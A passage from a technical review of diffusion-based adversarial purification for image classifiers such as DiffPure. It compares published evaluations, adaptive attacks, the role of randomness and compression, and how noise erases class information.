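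The majority test treats clean and attacked images alike, so its drop of 44 to 52 points is easier to interpret. Kassis and colleagues also report 35.16% for a test with one run per attack step. They give the same figure for a different test, with fewer attack steps and 20 runs on the final image, so it is unclear how reliable the figure is.

They also conclude that attacks tailored to purification do no better than an ordinary attack with correct gradients. Under majority voting with ten copies, the DiffHammer method beat the ordinary attack by only three images out of 256. In the worst-case test, however, it lowered accuracy to 10.16%, and its lead was 18 images. They dismiss this gap as random variation, but it is more than twice the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of this size (own arithmetic).

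The clearest case of a mistaken evaluation is MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10. The attacker's gradient has to pass through the guidance, which is itself a gradient, but standard software drops this path by default, so the original test attacked the defence with an incomplete gradient. When Kassis and colleagues restored the path, accuracy with the smaller classifier was 25.78% under majority voting and 2.73% in the worst case, both with 128 copies.

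### Attacks outside the usual budget

An attacker need not stay within an ℓ∞ budget as long as people still see the same picture. Kassis and colleagues therefore tested low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. They limited the change with LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on a neural network's features.

Against DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 copies, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with the other. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight copies, it reduced accuracy to 0% with all three classifiers tested.

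The attacker here works under a different limit and may change individual pixels by more than 8/255, so these figures do not continue the downward series from 70.64%. They are still relevant to Theorem 3.1, because the defence fails almost completely even though the divergence between clean and attacked images decreases for these attacks too. Natural images vary a great deal in their smooth, large-scale patterns, so such perturbations probably resemble the shift along the wide direction in the example, which a denoiser would correct very little.

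*TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, repeats the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 EOT samples. A version of DiffPure built on a different diffusion model scored 0.0%, as did a purifier with a single denoising step. The new purifier stayed substantially more robust, including when the attacker prepared the images against the DiffPure version. That result comes from the purifier's own developers, and DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for an independent attack before relying on it. A second group, which works on defences, has now also reported that standard purification fails.

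### The defenders' replies

Defenders can object that these attacks require a great deal of computation. Li and colleagues calculate that their evaluation runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for a single image. On the hardware that Kassis and colleagues used, one attack step with ten copies takes about 17 seconds, so 100 steps take nearly half an hour (own arithmetic).

That is a serious obstacle to testing a defence on thousands of images, but a minor one for an attacker who needs a single picture and can prepare it in advance. The defender also has to run every denoising step on every image. Li and colleagues found that with the deterministic sampler, five steps gave about the same robust accuracy as a hundred (42.2% against 41.2%). But a defender who saves time by cutting the steps from a hundred to five also cuts the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 20.

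A stronger objection is that all the attacks in the series assume a white-box attacker, who has the weights of both the classifier and the diffusion model. Li and colleagues also tested three attacks on SVHN that only send images to the system and observe its answers. These reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to between 9% and 17%, while DiffPure stayed above 92% and the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored between 67% and 80%. Purification may therefore be the better defence for a system that keeps its weights hidden, at least against these attacks.

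The defence's internals may not stay hidden, because DiffPure uses existing diffusion models, many of which are public. An attacker who suspects purification could put a public diffusion model in front of a substitute classifier and attack the two together. The SVHN test with transferred images does not cover this attack, because its perturbations were made against a classifier without purification. The attacker also does not need to know every detail of the defence. When Lee and Kim computed the attack with the deterministic sampler and defended with the random one at t* = 0.1, accuracy was only two points higher than with matching samplers.

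Defenders can also point out that 40% or 50% accuracy is far better than none. In the white-box test of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier scored 0% and DiffPure 42.2%. Adversarial training does better against the attack it trains on, and the strongest such classifier in their comparison reached 70.7% under the ℓ∞ budget. But it scored 8.5% under the ℓ1 budget of 12, compared with 44.3% for DiffPure, and 29.0% under the ℓ2 budget of 1, compared with 60.8%. This supports the claim that purification works better against attacks that weren't used in training, as long as the perturbations stay within similar budgets.

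Not every classifier benefits, though. Lee and Kim placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier whose robust accuracy was 69.0% by itself. Adding purification lowered it to 58.2% at t* = 0.1 and 53.0% at t* = 0.2. Earlier tests with adjoint gradients had suggested that the two defences strengthen each other.

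## Contraction or randomness: what the measured robustness rests on

Under strong adaptive attacks within the ℓ∞ budget, DiffPure still classifies nearly half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The contraction at t* = 0.1 is far too weak to guarantee this, although it may be stronger than guaranteed for real attacks. The robustness may also come from randomness, because DiffPure draws fresh noise in every run and an attacker has to choose a perturbation without knowing exactly what the purifier will do to it.

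### The same forward noise with different reverse processes

A comparison in the DiffPure paper partly separates the two explanations. Nie and colleagues changed how the purifier recovers an image while keeping the diffusion model, the classifier (WideResNet-28-10) and the attack (AutoAttack at 8/255) the same.

| Sampling method | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse process with fresh noise at every step | 89.02% | 70.64% |
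| Deterministic reverse process | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin dynamics | 87.36% | 38.54% |

Both reverse processes start from the same amount of forward noise, so for any attacked distribution q, the KL divergence at t* is the same, and Theorem 3.1 cannot explain a gap of 31 points. Nie and colleagues suggest that the deterministic process is easier to attack because it contains much less randomness. But randomness alone is not enough, since Langevin dynamics also adds noise at every step and did no better than the deterministic process. They explain that Langevin dynamics uses only the score for clean images, which is poorly suited to noisy or perturbed ones.

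Much of the gap seems to come from the attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, repeated the comparison with a smaller diffusion network and a stronger attack, which took 20 gradient steps and averaged each gradient over ten runs of the defence. The random reverse process scored 47.27% and the deterministic one 42.19%. With 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient, the scores fell to 41.02% and 36.23%. The gap was about five points in both tests, compared with 31 in the 2022 comparison. AutoAttack with adjoint gradients was probably much less effective against the random version, so the 2022 comparison mostly measured how much randomness hindered that attack.

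Averaging the gradients (EOT) partly removes this hindrance. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Liu and colleagues, again at 8/255 with 20 gradient steps. DDPM is the random sampler and DDIM the deterministic one.

| Purifier | No attack | One run per gradient | Ten runs per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
| DDPM | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
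| DDIM | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

With the averaging, every purifier loses 12 or 13 points of accuracy, including DDIM, whose forward noise is still random. Robustness measured without the averaging is therefore partly an artefact. The table does not show how much of the remaining accuracy also depends on randomness.

### Attackers who know the noise

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise values that the purifier would use in the test. The random sampler adds noise in the forward process and again at every reverse step, so they tested the two sources separately, using the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images.

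| What the attacker knows besides the networks' weights | Robust accuracy with DDPM |
|---|---|
| No noise values | 47.27% |
| The forward noise | 45.41% |
| The reverse noise | 35.25% |
| The forward and the reverse noise | 16.80% |

For DDIM, the forward noise is the only randomness, and an attacker who knows it removes almost all of the robustness. DDPM keeps about a third of its robust accuracy even when the attacker knows everything.

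The usual explanation does not easily account for the small effect of revealing the forward noise. Anyone who has both the noise ε and the noisy image x(t*) can subtract the noise, undo the shrinking and recover the original image exactly. The divergence between clean and attacked pairs (ε, x(t*)) is therefore the full KL(p‖q), as if nobody had added noise. It falls to KL(p_t*‖q_t*) only when we discard ε. By the chain rule, the contraction in Theorem 3.1 consists entirely of what an observer loses by not knowing the noise, so an attacker who knows ε faces no forward contraction. Yet revealing ε lowered robust accuracy by only 1.9 points, about the size of the sampling error for this many images (own arithmetic).

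Hiding the forward noise does improve robustness by 18 points when the attacker already knows the reverse noise. Hiding either noise apparently gives much of the same protection, and the attack becomes far more effective only when the attacker knows both.

The reverse noise also contracts the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. A supporter of the contraction argument could point to this, but the explanation would then no longer rest on the forward process drowning out the perturbation before denoising starts. The protection would also depend on the attacker's ignorance of the noise at every stage.

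Yuezhang and Wei ran a similar fixed-randomness evaluation, in which attacker and defence use the same noise samples. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 200 from ImageNet. Full gradients were too computationally demanding on ImageNet, so they used BPDA there.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, one run per gradient | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh noise, 15 runs per gradient | 59.3% | 59.0% |
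| Same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 67% to 69% on ImageNet, whether or not the noise was fixed. Yuezhang and Wei conclude that most of the robustness reported earlier came from randomness. The fall from 71.9% to 23.7% overstates that share, because 71.9% comes from a weak attack. If the starting point is instead 46.84%, Lee and Kim's result for the same type of classifier, the loss is about half of the robust accuracy rather than two thirds (own arithmetic). The 29.5% for ImageNet is probably too high as well, since BPDA is usually weaker than an attack with full gradients.

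### Why one perturbation does not fit all noise

A perturbation computed for one set of noise values works poorly when the purifier draws another. In Yuezhang and Wei's test, accuracy under attack was 23.7% when the purifier used the same noise the perturbations were computed for, and 77.4% when it drew different noise. Perturbations computed for two different sets of noise had an average correlation of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

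The perturbations found with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best fixed-noise perturbations. Yuezhang and Wei take this as a sign that EOT is far from optimal. They describe it as a transfer attack because it attacks the average of all versions of the purifier but is tested on a single version.

The low correlation has two possible causes. The attacker may have averaged too few runs, or the best perturbations for different sets of noise may have little in common. A simple model separates these causes by treating each best perturbation as the sum of a part shared by all sets of noise and an independent part specific to one set. A correlation of 0.08 between two sets then means the shared part contributes 8% of the squared length. With unlimited averaging, an attacker could isolate the shared part, but its correlation with the best perturbation for any one set would be only √0.0818,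 or 0.29. With 15 runs the correlation would be 0.22, somewhat above the measured 0.17 (own arithmetic). More computation would help a little, but under this model no amount would bring an attacker who lacks the noise values close to a correlation of 1.

Yuezhang and Wei connect correlation to robustness through the shape of the region where a classifier errs. In their model, a perturbation causes an error if its component along one direction exceeds a threshold. The harmful perturbations of a given length form a cap on a sphere around the image. A perturbation with a correlation of 0.17 moves the image only 17% as far along the harmful direction as the most harmful perturbation of the same length, so it often stays below the threshold.

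In tests of the classifier alone on 1,000 images, they started from random directions for each image and gradually turned them towards the adversarial one. Accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the way, which fits a cap with a sharp edge. For the purifier, robustness also decreased as the correlation with the fixed-noise attack increased. But no attack had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, and at 1 the difference from the fixed-noise result is zero by definition. The data therefore support the trend among weakly correlated attacks but do not establish the curve between 0.2 and 1.

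Liu and colleagues looked for a shared harmful direction more directly. They averaged the adversarial direction over 128 known sets of noise and found that the classifier's error grew moderately along it, but steeply along the direction for a single known set. They conclude that randomness helps even against an attacker who knows every noise set the defender might use. The test covered 128 images and perturbations from a single gradient step, so a longer search might find a more harmful shared direction.

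### The forward process moves the image and the reverse process shrinks the perturbation

When the noise is known, the forward process adds the same pattern to a clean image and its attacked copy, so the difference between them only shrinks from δ to √α(t*)·δ. On the usual schedule, 95% of the perturbation's length remains at t* = 0.1.

(Yuezhang and Wei give this factor as about 0.90. That is the value of α itself, and distances shrink by its square root, 0.947. Their measurements agree with the larger factor. They found noisy images about 9.0 from their originals, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A factor of 0.947 implies noise of length 8.9, while 0.90 would imply 12.1 (own arithmetic). Either way, the forward process shrinks the perturbation very little.)

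The reverse process shrinks it much more. Yuezhang and Wei took slightly changed copies of an image, which lay 1.004 from their centre on average. After they purified every copy with the same noise, the average distance was 0.241. When they instead purified a single clean image many times with fresh noise, the results lay 3.282 from their centre on average. The purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance as the changes in the input did.

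This explains how purification can move an image away from its original and still weaken an attack. For each set of noise values, the purifier sends the whole neighbourhood of an image to a small region around the purified version of the clean image. An attacker who knows the noise can only move the output a short distance within this region, and one who doesn't also does not know where the region will be.

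The shrinking comes from the score. If neighbouring score vectors point towards each other, a step along them brings neighbouring images closer together. For one reverse step with noise variance β_i, the average factor on a small random perturbation is approximately

(1 + (β_i/d)·∇·s) / √(1−β_i).

Here d is the number of colour values, and ∇·s is the sum of the rates at which each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. This sum is negative where the score vectors converge. For clean images that hardly vary, the first reverse step from t* = 0.1 shrinks a perturbation by about 2%, and later steps shrink it more (own arithmetic).

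In the earlier Gaussian example, the random sampler removes more of a shift between two images than the deterministic one does. When both images pass through the reverse process with the same noise, the noise cancels in the difference between them, leaving only the score's effect. The deterministic process follows the score at half strength. The random process follows it at full strength, and its added noise compensates for the stronger pull. With an exact score, the share of a shift that survives the deterministic process is the square root of the share that survives the random one (own calculation at t* = 0.1, including the forward process).

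| Standard deviation of the data along the direction | Shift left by the random process | Shift left by the deterministic process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% |

In every row, the random process removes more of the shift than the deterministic process does, even when the attacker knows all its noise. Part of its advantage therefore does not depend on keeping the noise secret. This fits the fixed-randomness results at 100 steps, where the random sampler kept 23.7% accuracy and the deterministic one kept 10.9%.

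### Compression rates and robust accuracy

Yuezhang and Wei summarise the shrinking in one number, the compression rate. For a clean image x₀, a small perturbation η and a purifier f with fixed noise, it is

‖f(x₀ + η) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖η‖,

averaged over random choices of η. A rate of 0.2 means that a random perturbation keeps a fifth of its length. Measuring it requires only running the purifier, with no attack and no gradients.

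They measured the compression rate for the same fifteen CIFAR-10 settings they used for FID. The table lists nine of these settings in order of compression rate, with the robust accuracy of each under the fixed-noise attack.

| Sampler and steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-only, 150 | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| DDPM, 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| DDPM, 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDIM, 150 | 0.241 | 15.6% |
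| Reverse-only, 50 | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| DDIM, 100 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| DDPM, 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| Reverse-only, 20 | 0.355 | 3.5% |
| DDIM, 20 | 0.499 | 0.4% |

Across all fifteen settings, stronger compression goes with higher accuracy almost without exception. The rank correlation between the two is 0.99, compared with 0.62 between accuracy and distance to the clean population as measured by FID (own arithmetic). The reverse-only sampler had some of the worst FIDs, but its accuracy is in line with its compression rate. It also shows that a purifier can be robust to known noise without any forward noise, and therefore without the step that Theorem 3.1 describes.

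Accuracy follows a sigmoid as the compression rate falls, and Yuezhang and Wei trace the curve's shape to the classifier. Every image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. A purifier with a compression rate of 0.231 reduces a budget of 8/255 to the equivalent of about 1.8/255 (own arithmetic), which fools only images whose smallest perturbation is below that. Most of these smallest perturbations are close to a typical size, so accuracy changes little at first as the compression rate falls, then rises steeply around a compression rate of 0.2. If the curve continues to a rate of zero, it ends near the accuracy on clean images.

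This account predicts robust accuracy from the compression rate and the classifier's smallest perturbations. At 100 steps, it predicted 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for the reverse-only sampler and 10.6% for DDIM. Accuracy under the fixed-noise attack was 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%, respectively. The match is good for such a simple theory, though the prediction for the reverse-only sampler is six points too high.

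An average over random perturbations can easily overstate how much a purifier compresses adversarial ones, because an attacker can choose the directions that the purifier compresses least. The fifteen settings also share one dataset and one classifier, so they do not show that the relation holds for others.

ImageNet may already be an exception. For the DDPM sampler there, Yuezhang and Wei measured a compression rate of 0.147 and predicted a robust accuracy of 42% to 46%. They present their ImageNet predictions as untested, but their BPDA attack with fixed noise had reduced accuracy to 29.5%, apparently with the same diffusion model. Accuracy without an attack was 73.6% in the prediction and 68.5% in the attack experiment, so the setups may have differed. If they were otherwise the same, the prediction is at least 12 points too high.

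Changing the denoiser gives better evidence that it contributes to robustness itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on images with perturbations designed to fool a classifier. To keep these perturbations similar to the noise that a diffusion model expects, they replaced each value with a Gaussian value of the same rank. Robust accuracy rose from 47.27% to 51.46% for DDPM, and from 55.96% to 62.11% for DiffPure. Fine-tuning on clean images left DDPM at 47.27%, and fine-tuning with perturbations made without the classifier left it at 46.97%, so the gain did not come from extra training alone. Accuracy also rose significantly when the attacker knew all the noise, an improvement that hiding the noise from the attacker cannot explain.

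### Whether secret noise counts as a defence

Liu and colleagues tested one purifier under one attack and found a robust accuracy of 47% when the attacker did not know the noise the purifier used, and 17% when the attacker did. Researchers disagree about what to call the 30-point difference.

Yuezhang and Wei attribute robustness that disappears when the noise is fixed to gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients unhelpful to the attacker but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. They reserve "bona fide robustness" for what survives with fixed noise. Stochastic gradients have misled evaluators before, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from a series of broken defences that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled use for it.

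Liu and colleagues start from similar measurements and treat randomness as a source of protection to develop further. On this view, a defender can publish the purifier and keep the noise secret, as a website can publish its login software and keep its passwords secret. The defender draws fresh noise only after the attacker has prepared the image, so the attacker cannot know it in advance.

"Masking" describes well the accuracy points that disappeared when evaluators used better gradients and more averaging, because those attackers had no more information than before. It fits the remaining 30 points less well, because Li and colleagues found that doubling the averaging or the number of steps no longer lowered DiffPure's accuracy. The correlation model above suggests why more averaging would not help an attacker much. Within the ℓ∞ budget, then, the noise probably protects an image against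 a single attempt by an attacker who cannot predict the noise. A perturbation that works for most noise values may still exist, and the low-frequency attacks outside this budget found such perturbations for nearly every image.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing the noise to check the attack. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls. The results of Liu and colleagues pass this check, since the attack is strongest when all the noise is known and weakens as more of it is hidden. In this procedure the fixed-noise score tests the attack, and the score with fresh noise still describes what an attacker who doesn't know the noise can achieve.

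However, the noise has to stay secret in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that a program usually generates its noise from a seed, and an attacker who learns the seed or the generator's state can reproduce all of it. A defender can prevent this with an unpredictable source of randomness, but repeated attempts are harder to prevent. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues point out that a defence that classifies an image correctly with probability p in each run survives N attempts with probability only p^N. Repeating an attempt against a deterministic defence gains nothing, because the defence gives the same answer every time.

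Lucas and colleagues argue from this that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They also claim that DiffPure barely needs randomness. In their test, accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed set of forward noise, and 83% when the purifier alternated between two such sets. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from deterministic denoising.

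These figures conflict with the much lower scores that the other two groups measured under fixed noise, and there are good reasons to trust the higher figures less. Lucas and colleagues treat the forward noise as DiffPure's only random part, although the standard reverse process adds noise at every step. If their test left that noise random, it resembles the test in which Liu and colleagues gave the attacker only the forward noise, where most of the robustness also remained. The attack Lucas and colleagues used was also weak. DiffPure's 88% accuracy under it is almost what DiffPure achieves with no attack, so the attack found very few of the perturbations that later evaluations found.

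### Averaging the noise away

A defender can also remove the dependence on secrecy by purifying an image many times and averaging the classifier's outputs. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes an earlier random purifier, defines the defended classifier in exactly this way:

F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

where T is the random purifier and f the classifier. F is deterministic even though T is random. The paper argues that a fair evaluation has to target F, and that an attacker should average enough runs to approximate it before declaring success. With this definition there is no secret to learn, because no single noise value matters.

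Majority voting is closely related to this average. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure with a vote over 128 purified copies kept 47.72% accuracy under attack. With that many copies, the outcome depends little on which noise the purifier draws, so keeping the noise secret can hardly account for the result. Randomness still contributes, because a perturbation has to fool the classifier on most of the differently purified images. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare purification with randomised smoothing. The classifier's error can rise steeply in some direction around the image for each single noise value, yet be smooth when averaged over many values.

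The drawback is the amount of computation. Denoising 128 copies of one image at a hundred steps per copy requires 12,800 runs of the diffusion network (own arithmetic).

Adding more randomness to a single run takes less computation, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Liu and colleagues inserted extra random correction steps into the reverse process and found, in a preliminary test, higher robust accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy. Nie and colleagues had seen the same trade-off when they drew t* at random. Liu and colleagues report that Gao, Shumailov, Fawaz and Papernot reached a related conclusion in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-Processing Defenses* (2022), suggesting that the forward noise improves robustness by making the classifier less invariant, meaning that its answer depends more on the noise. Denoising would then restore the invariance and so undermine the robustness.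 If this is right, a purifier that perfectly restored the classifier's accuracy on noisy images would also remove much of the protection the noise provided.

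## Why the same noise erases what distinguishes the classes

Theorem 3.1 holds for any two populations of images, so p and q can also be the cat images and the dog images in a test set. Noise brings these populations closer together, just as it does clean and attacked images. This works against premise 5, which requires a picture of a dog to remain a picture of a dog after purification.

### A limit on every classifier behind the purifier

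By the theorem, the KL divergence between noisy cats and noisy dogs falls at a rate of ½β(t) times the mean squared difference between the two classes' scores.

With more than two classes, the natural measure is the mutual information between the label Y and the noisy image X_t. This is the average amount by which seeing the noisy image reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; X_t) = Σ_y π_y · KL(p_{y,t}‖p_t).

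Here π_y is the share of images in class y, p_{y,t} is the noisy distribution of that class, and p_t is the noisy distribution of all images together. Each term compares two populations under the same noise, so every term falls, and so does the sum. For ten equally common classes, the sum starts at no more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and ends near zero.

Denoising cannot restore the lost information. The reverse process receives only the noisy image and fresh random numbers unrelated to the label. By the data-processing inequality, the purified image contains no more information about the original label than the noisy image did. The purifier may return a sharp image of a cat, but the sharpness is no evidence that the original photograph showed one.

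This puts a cap on accuracy. Given a noisy image, the best possible classifier picks the most probable label. For two equally common classes, its accuracy is

½ · (1 + TV(p_{cat,t}, p_{dog,t})).

A purifier followed by a classifier is one way of turning a noisy image into a label, so it cannot exceed the cap at t*. A larger diffusion model or a retrained classifier may bring the defence closer to that cap, but neither can raise it.

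Nobody can calculate the cap for real photographs, but any purifier's accuracy is a lower bound on it. Nie and colleagues measured 89% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images at t* = 0.1, so noise at that level leaves enough information to classify at least 89% of them correctly.

### Two classes in one direction and in twenty-five

Suppose two equally common classes differ along a single direction. One has its mean at −0.3 and the other at +0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier answers by the sign, and its accuracy at time t is

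Φ( 0.3·√α / √(0.01·α + 1 − α) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. If the classes differ in the same way along 25 independent directions, the number inside Φ is five times as large. The table compares this best accuracy with the accuracy of a perfect denoiser followed by the best classifier (own arithmetic).

| Time t | One direction: best possible | One direction: perfect denoiser | 25 directions: best possible | 25 directions: perfect denoiser |
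|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 72% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 53% | 89% | 84% |

The denoiser does worse than the cap because it samples its output from the posterior. If a noisy image is 80% likely to be a cat and 20% likely to be a dog, the best classifier always labels it a cat, but the denoiser turns it into a dog in a fifth of its runs.

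The 25 directions help because their evidence adds up. A class difference can therefore survive the noise if it is large or spread over many pixels. A full-budget perturbation is also spread over many pixels, so it can survive too. At t* = 0.1 it shifts an image by 10.2 standard deviations of the noise, while the two classes in the 25-direction example are 8.5 standard deviations apart (own arithmetic).

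Noise can make an attack more harmful. In the one-direction example, if an attack moves every image 0.1 towards the other class, the best possible accuracy without noise falls from 99.9% to 97.7%. With noise at t* = 0.1, it falls from 80% to 71%, because the noisy classes already overlap, so the same shift moves many more images across the boundary (own arithmetic).

The cap applies to a single noisy copy. A defender who combines ten copies, each with fresh noise, has more information, and in the one-direction example this raises the cap at t* = 0.1 from 80% to 98%. But combining copies also reduces the noise that masks the perturbation. The full-budget perturbation then amounts to 32 standard deviations instead of 10.2 (own arithmetic).

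### Class differences have to be larger than perturbations

If images vary little within each class, two classes whose centres lie a distance D apart differ after noising by about

D · √(α/(1−α))

standard deviations of the noise. For a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ the same formula holds with ‖δ‖ in place of D. The ratio between the two is D/‖δ‖ at every t, so Gaussian noise hides whichever difference is shorter first, whether that is the perturbation or the class. The washing-out argument thus has a hidden premise, which is that class differences are larger than adversarial perturbations.

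At t = 0.5, the length of a full ℓ∞ perturbation on CIFAR-10 is about one standard deviation of the noise, and an observer who knows the image and the perturbation still detects it 69% of the time. For the best possible accuracy between two classes to reach 95% at that noise level, their centres have to be 3.3 standard deviations apart. That is a distance of about 11, roughly three times the perturbation's length of 3.48 (own arithmetic).

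A perturbation can leave the correct label unchanged and still be longer than the difference between the classes. In the 25-direction example, the classes are 3.0 apart, which is less than the length of a full-budget perturbation across all 3,072 colour values. If the class difference lies in 25 of those values, each differs by 0.6, and an attacker who may change each value by 0.063 can cover only a tenth of the gap. The attack therefore cannot change the correct label, but noise still hides the class difference before it hides the perturbation (own arithmetic). This happens because the ℓ∞ budget limits the change per value, whereas Gaussian noise hides differences according to their Euclidean length.

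The premise is plausible for dogs and lorries, but less so for classes that differ in small details, such as two similar species of bird. Shrinking the 25-direction example by a factor of ten puts the class means at ±0.03 and the standard deviation at 0.01. The classes are still as easy to separate without noise, but at t* = 0.1 the best possible accuracy is 67%, while the perturbation is as visible as before (own arithmetic).

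A larger perturbation budget forces the defender to add more noise, which erases more of the difference between the classes. If the ℓ∞ budget doubles to 16/255, the defender has to increase t* from 0.1 to 0.19 to hide the perturbation as well as before. This lowers the best possible accuracy from 80% to 67% in the one-direction example, and from almost 100% to 98.5% with 25 directions (own arithmetic).

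### Why fine detail disappears first

Noise should remove small details from a photograph before it removes large shapes. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies describe edges and texture. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the strength of these patterns falls as a power law with frequency. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it overwhelms the weak high frequencies before the stronger low ones.

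In photographs, a pattern's average amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so the frequency at which image and noise are equally strong is roughly proportional to √(α/(1−α)). Going from t = 0.1 to t = 0.3 lowers this frequency by a factor of about 3.6, and going from t = 0.1 to t = 0.5 lowers it by a factor of about 10 (own arithmetic). Adding more noise therefore acts like a stronger blur, and denoising has to generate new detail to replace what was lost.

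This favours purification if perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, and there is evidence that ordinary ones do. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) split clean and attacked images into an amplitude spectrum (how strong each wave pattern is) and a phase spectrum (where its peaks lie). The damage to both spectra tended to increase with frequency for several classifiers, attacks and limits on perturbation size.

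They also derive how the forward process affects the two spectra, and conclude that it increasingly disrupts all frequencies, including the low ones that the attack had hardly changed. They therefore criticise DiffPure for destroying more of the image than it needs to. However, their formulas are approximations for weak noise, and the formula for the phase gives no real number when the noise exceeds the signal.

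To restore the low frequencies, their purifier, FreqPure, estimates the clean image at every reverse step and replaces the low-frequency part of the estimate's amplitude spectrum with the input's. It keeps the low-frequency phase within a narrow range around the input's rather than copying it, because attacks affect the phase at all frequencies. On CIFAR-10, Pei and colleagues report 92.2% accuracy without an attack and 59.4% under a projected gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They list 56.8% for DiffPure, ten points more than Lee and Kim measured with the same type of classifier and attack, so the table understates the improvement over DiffPure. *MANI-Pure* (2025) combines FreqPure with forward noise that varies with the strength of each frequency.

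The cap on label information does not apply to FreqPure, because its reverse process uses the input as well as the noisy image. For the same reason, it also loses the contraction theorem's protection. Any change the attacker makes to the input's low-frequency amplitudes passes directly into the output.

The spectral argument also explains why more noise is a poor defence against the low-frequency attacks that Kassis and colleagues used on DiffPure. These perturbations occupy the same low frequencies as the broad shapes and colours that help identify an object, so noise strong enough to hide the perturbations also hides much of the information about the class. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that optimise the amplitude or phase directly. In their main tests, Pei and colleagues used only ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, so those tests do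 not show how well FreqPure would withstand an attack on the frequencies it preserves.

### When a denoised image changes class

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) measured how much noise must be added to an ImageNet photograph before denoising it produces an image of something else. They noised images to a time t, denoised them with a diffusion model that receives no class labels, and compared the results with the originals using the internal activations of an image classifier. The classifier's early layers respond to local details, and its last layer gives the class.

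With little noise, only local details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. At about half of the full noising time, the similarity in the last layer dropped sharply, which indicates a change of class. On the usual schedule, an image keeps 28% of its contrast at that point (own arithmetic). *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the transition slightly later, at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full time, but uses a different sign of it, a peak in how strongly changes in different parts of the image are correlated.

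Both values are far above DiffPure's t* of 0.15 for ImageNet, so premise 5 holds for a typical photograph at that setting. It can still fail for many other photographs. Sclocchi and colleagues plot the most common similarity at each time, so their plot does not show how early the first images change class.

Their most surprising result was that some local features survived into an image of a different class. The similarity in the early layers fell smoothly, and after the class transition it was higher than in the last layer. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights. This contradicts a common description of diffusion models, in which large amounts of noise preserve only large-scale features. It also weakens the intuition behind DiffPure that noise removes local structure first and the label last.

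The spectral explanation is still valid, because it concerns the strength of wave patterns, and a local feature such as an ear or a headlight contains both low and high frequencies. But it does not imply that everything local, including adversarial perturbations, disappears before the class does.

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the sudden loss of the class with a simple model of images. A class label expands into two features, each of these into two simpler ones, and so on for ten levels. There are 32 possible features at each level, and each can expand in 8 ways. Only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs ever occur, so an observer who knows the rules can correct errors in a noisy feature by looking at its neighbour. If p is the average probability that the observer assigns to the correct feature at one level, the probability one level higher is approximately

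p′ = (p² + f·c·(1−p²)) / (p² + f·(1−p²)),

with f = 0.25, the share of pairs that occur, and c = 7/255.

Repeating this step gives a threshold at p = 0.29. If the noise leaves the observer 40% sure of each lowest-level feature, the errors cancel, and after ten levels the observer is 99% sure of the class. At 20%, the errors accumulate and the probability falls to 3%, which is chance level for 32 classes (own arithmetic). The observer can therefore still identify a class after heavy damage to every local feature, because so many features support it, but can lose it after a little more noise.

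### Similar classes merge first

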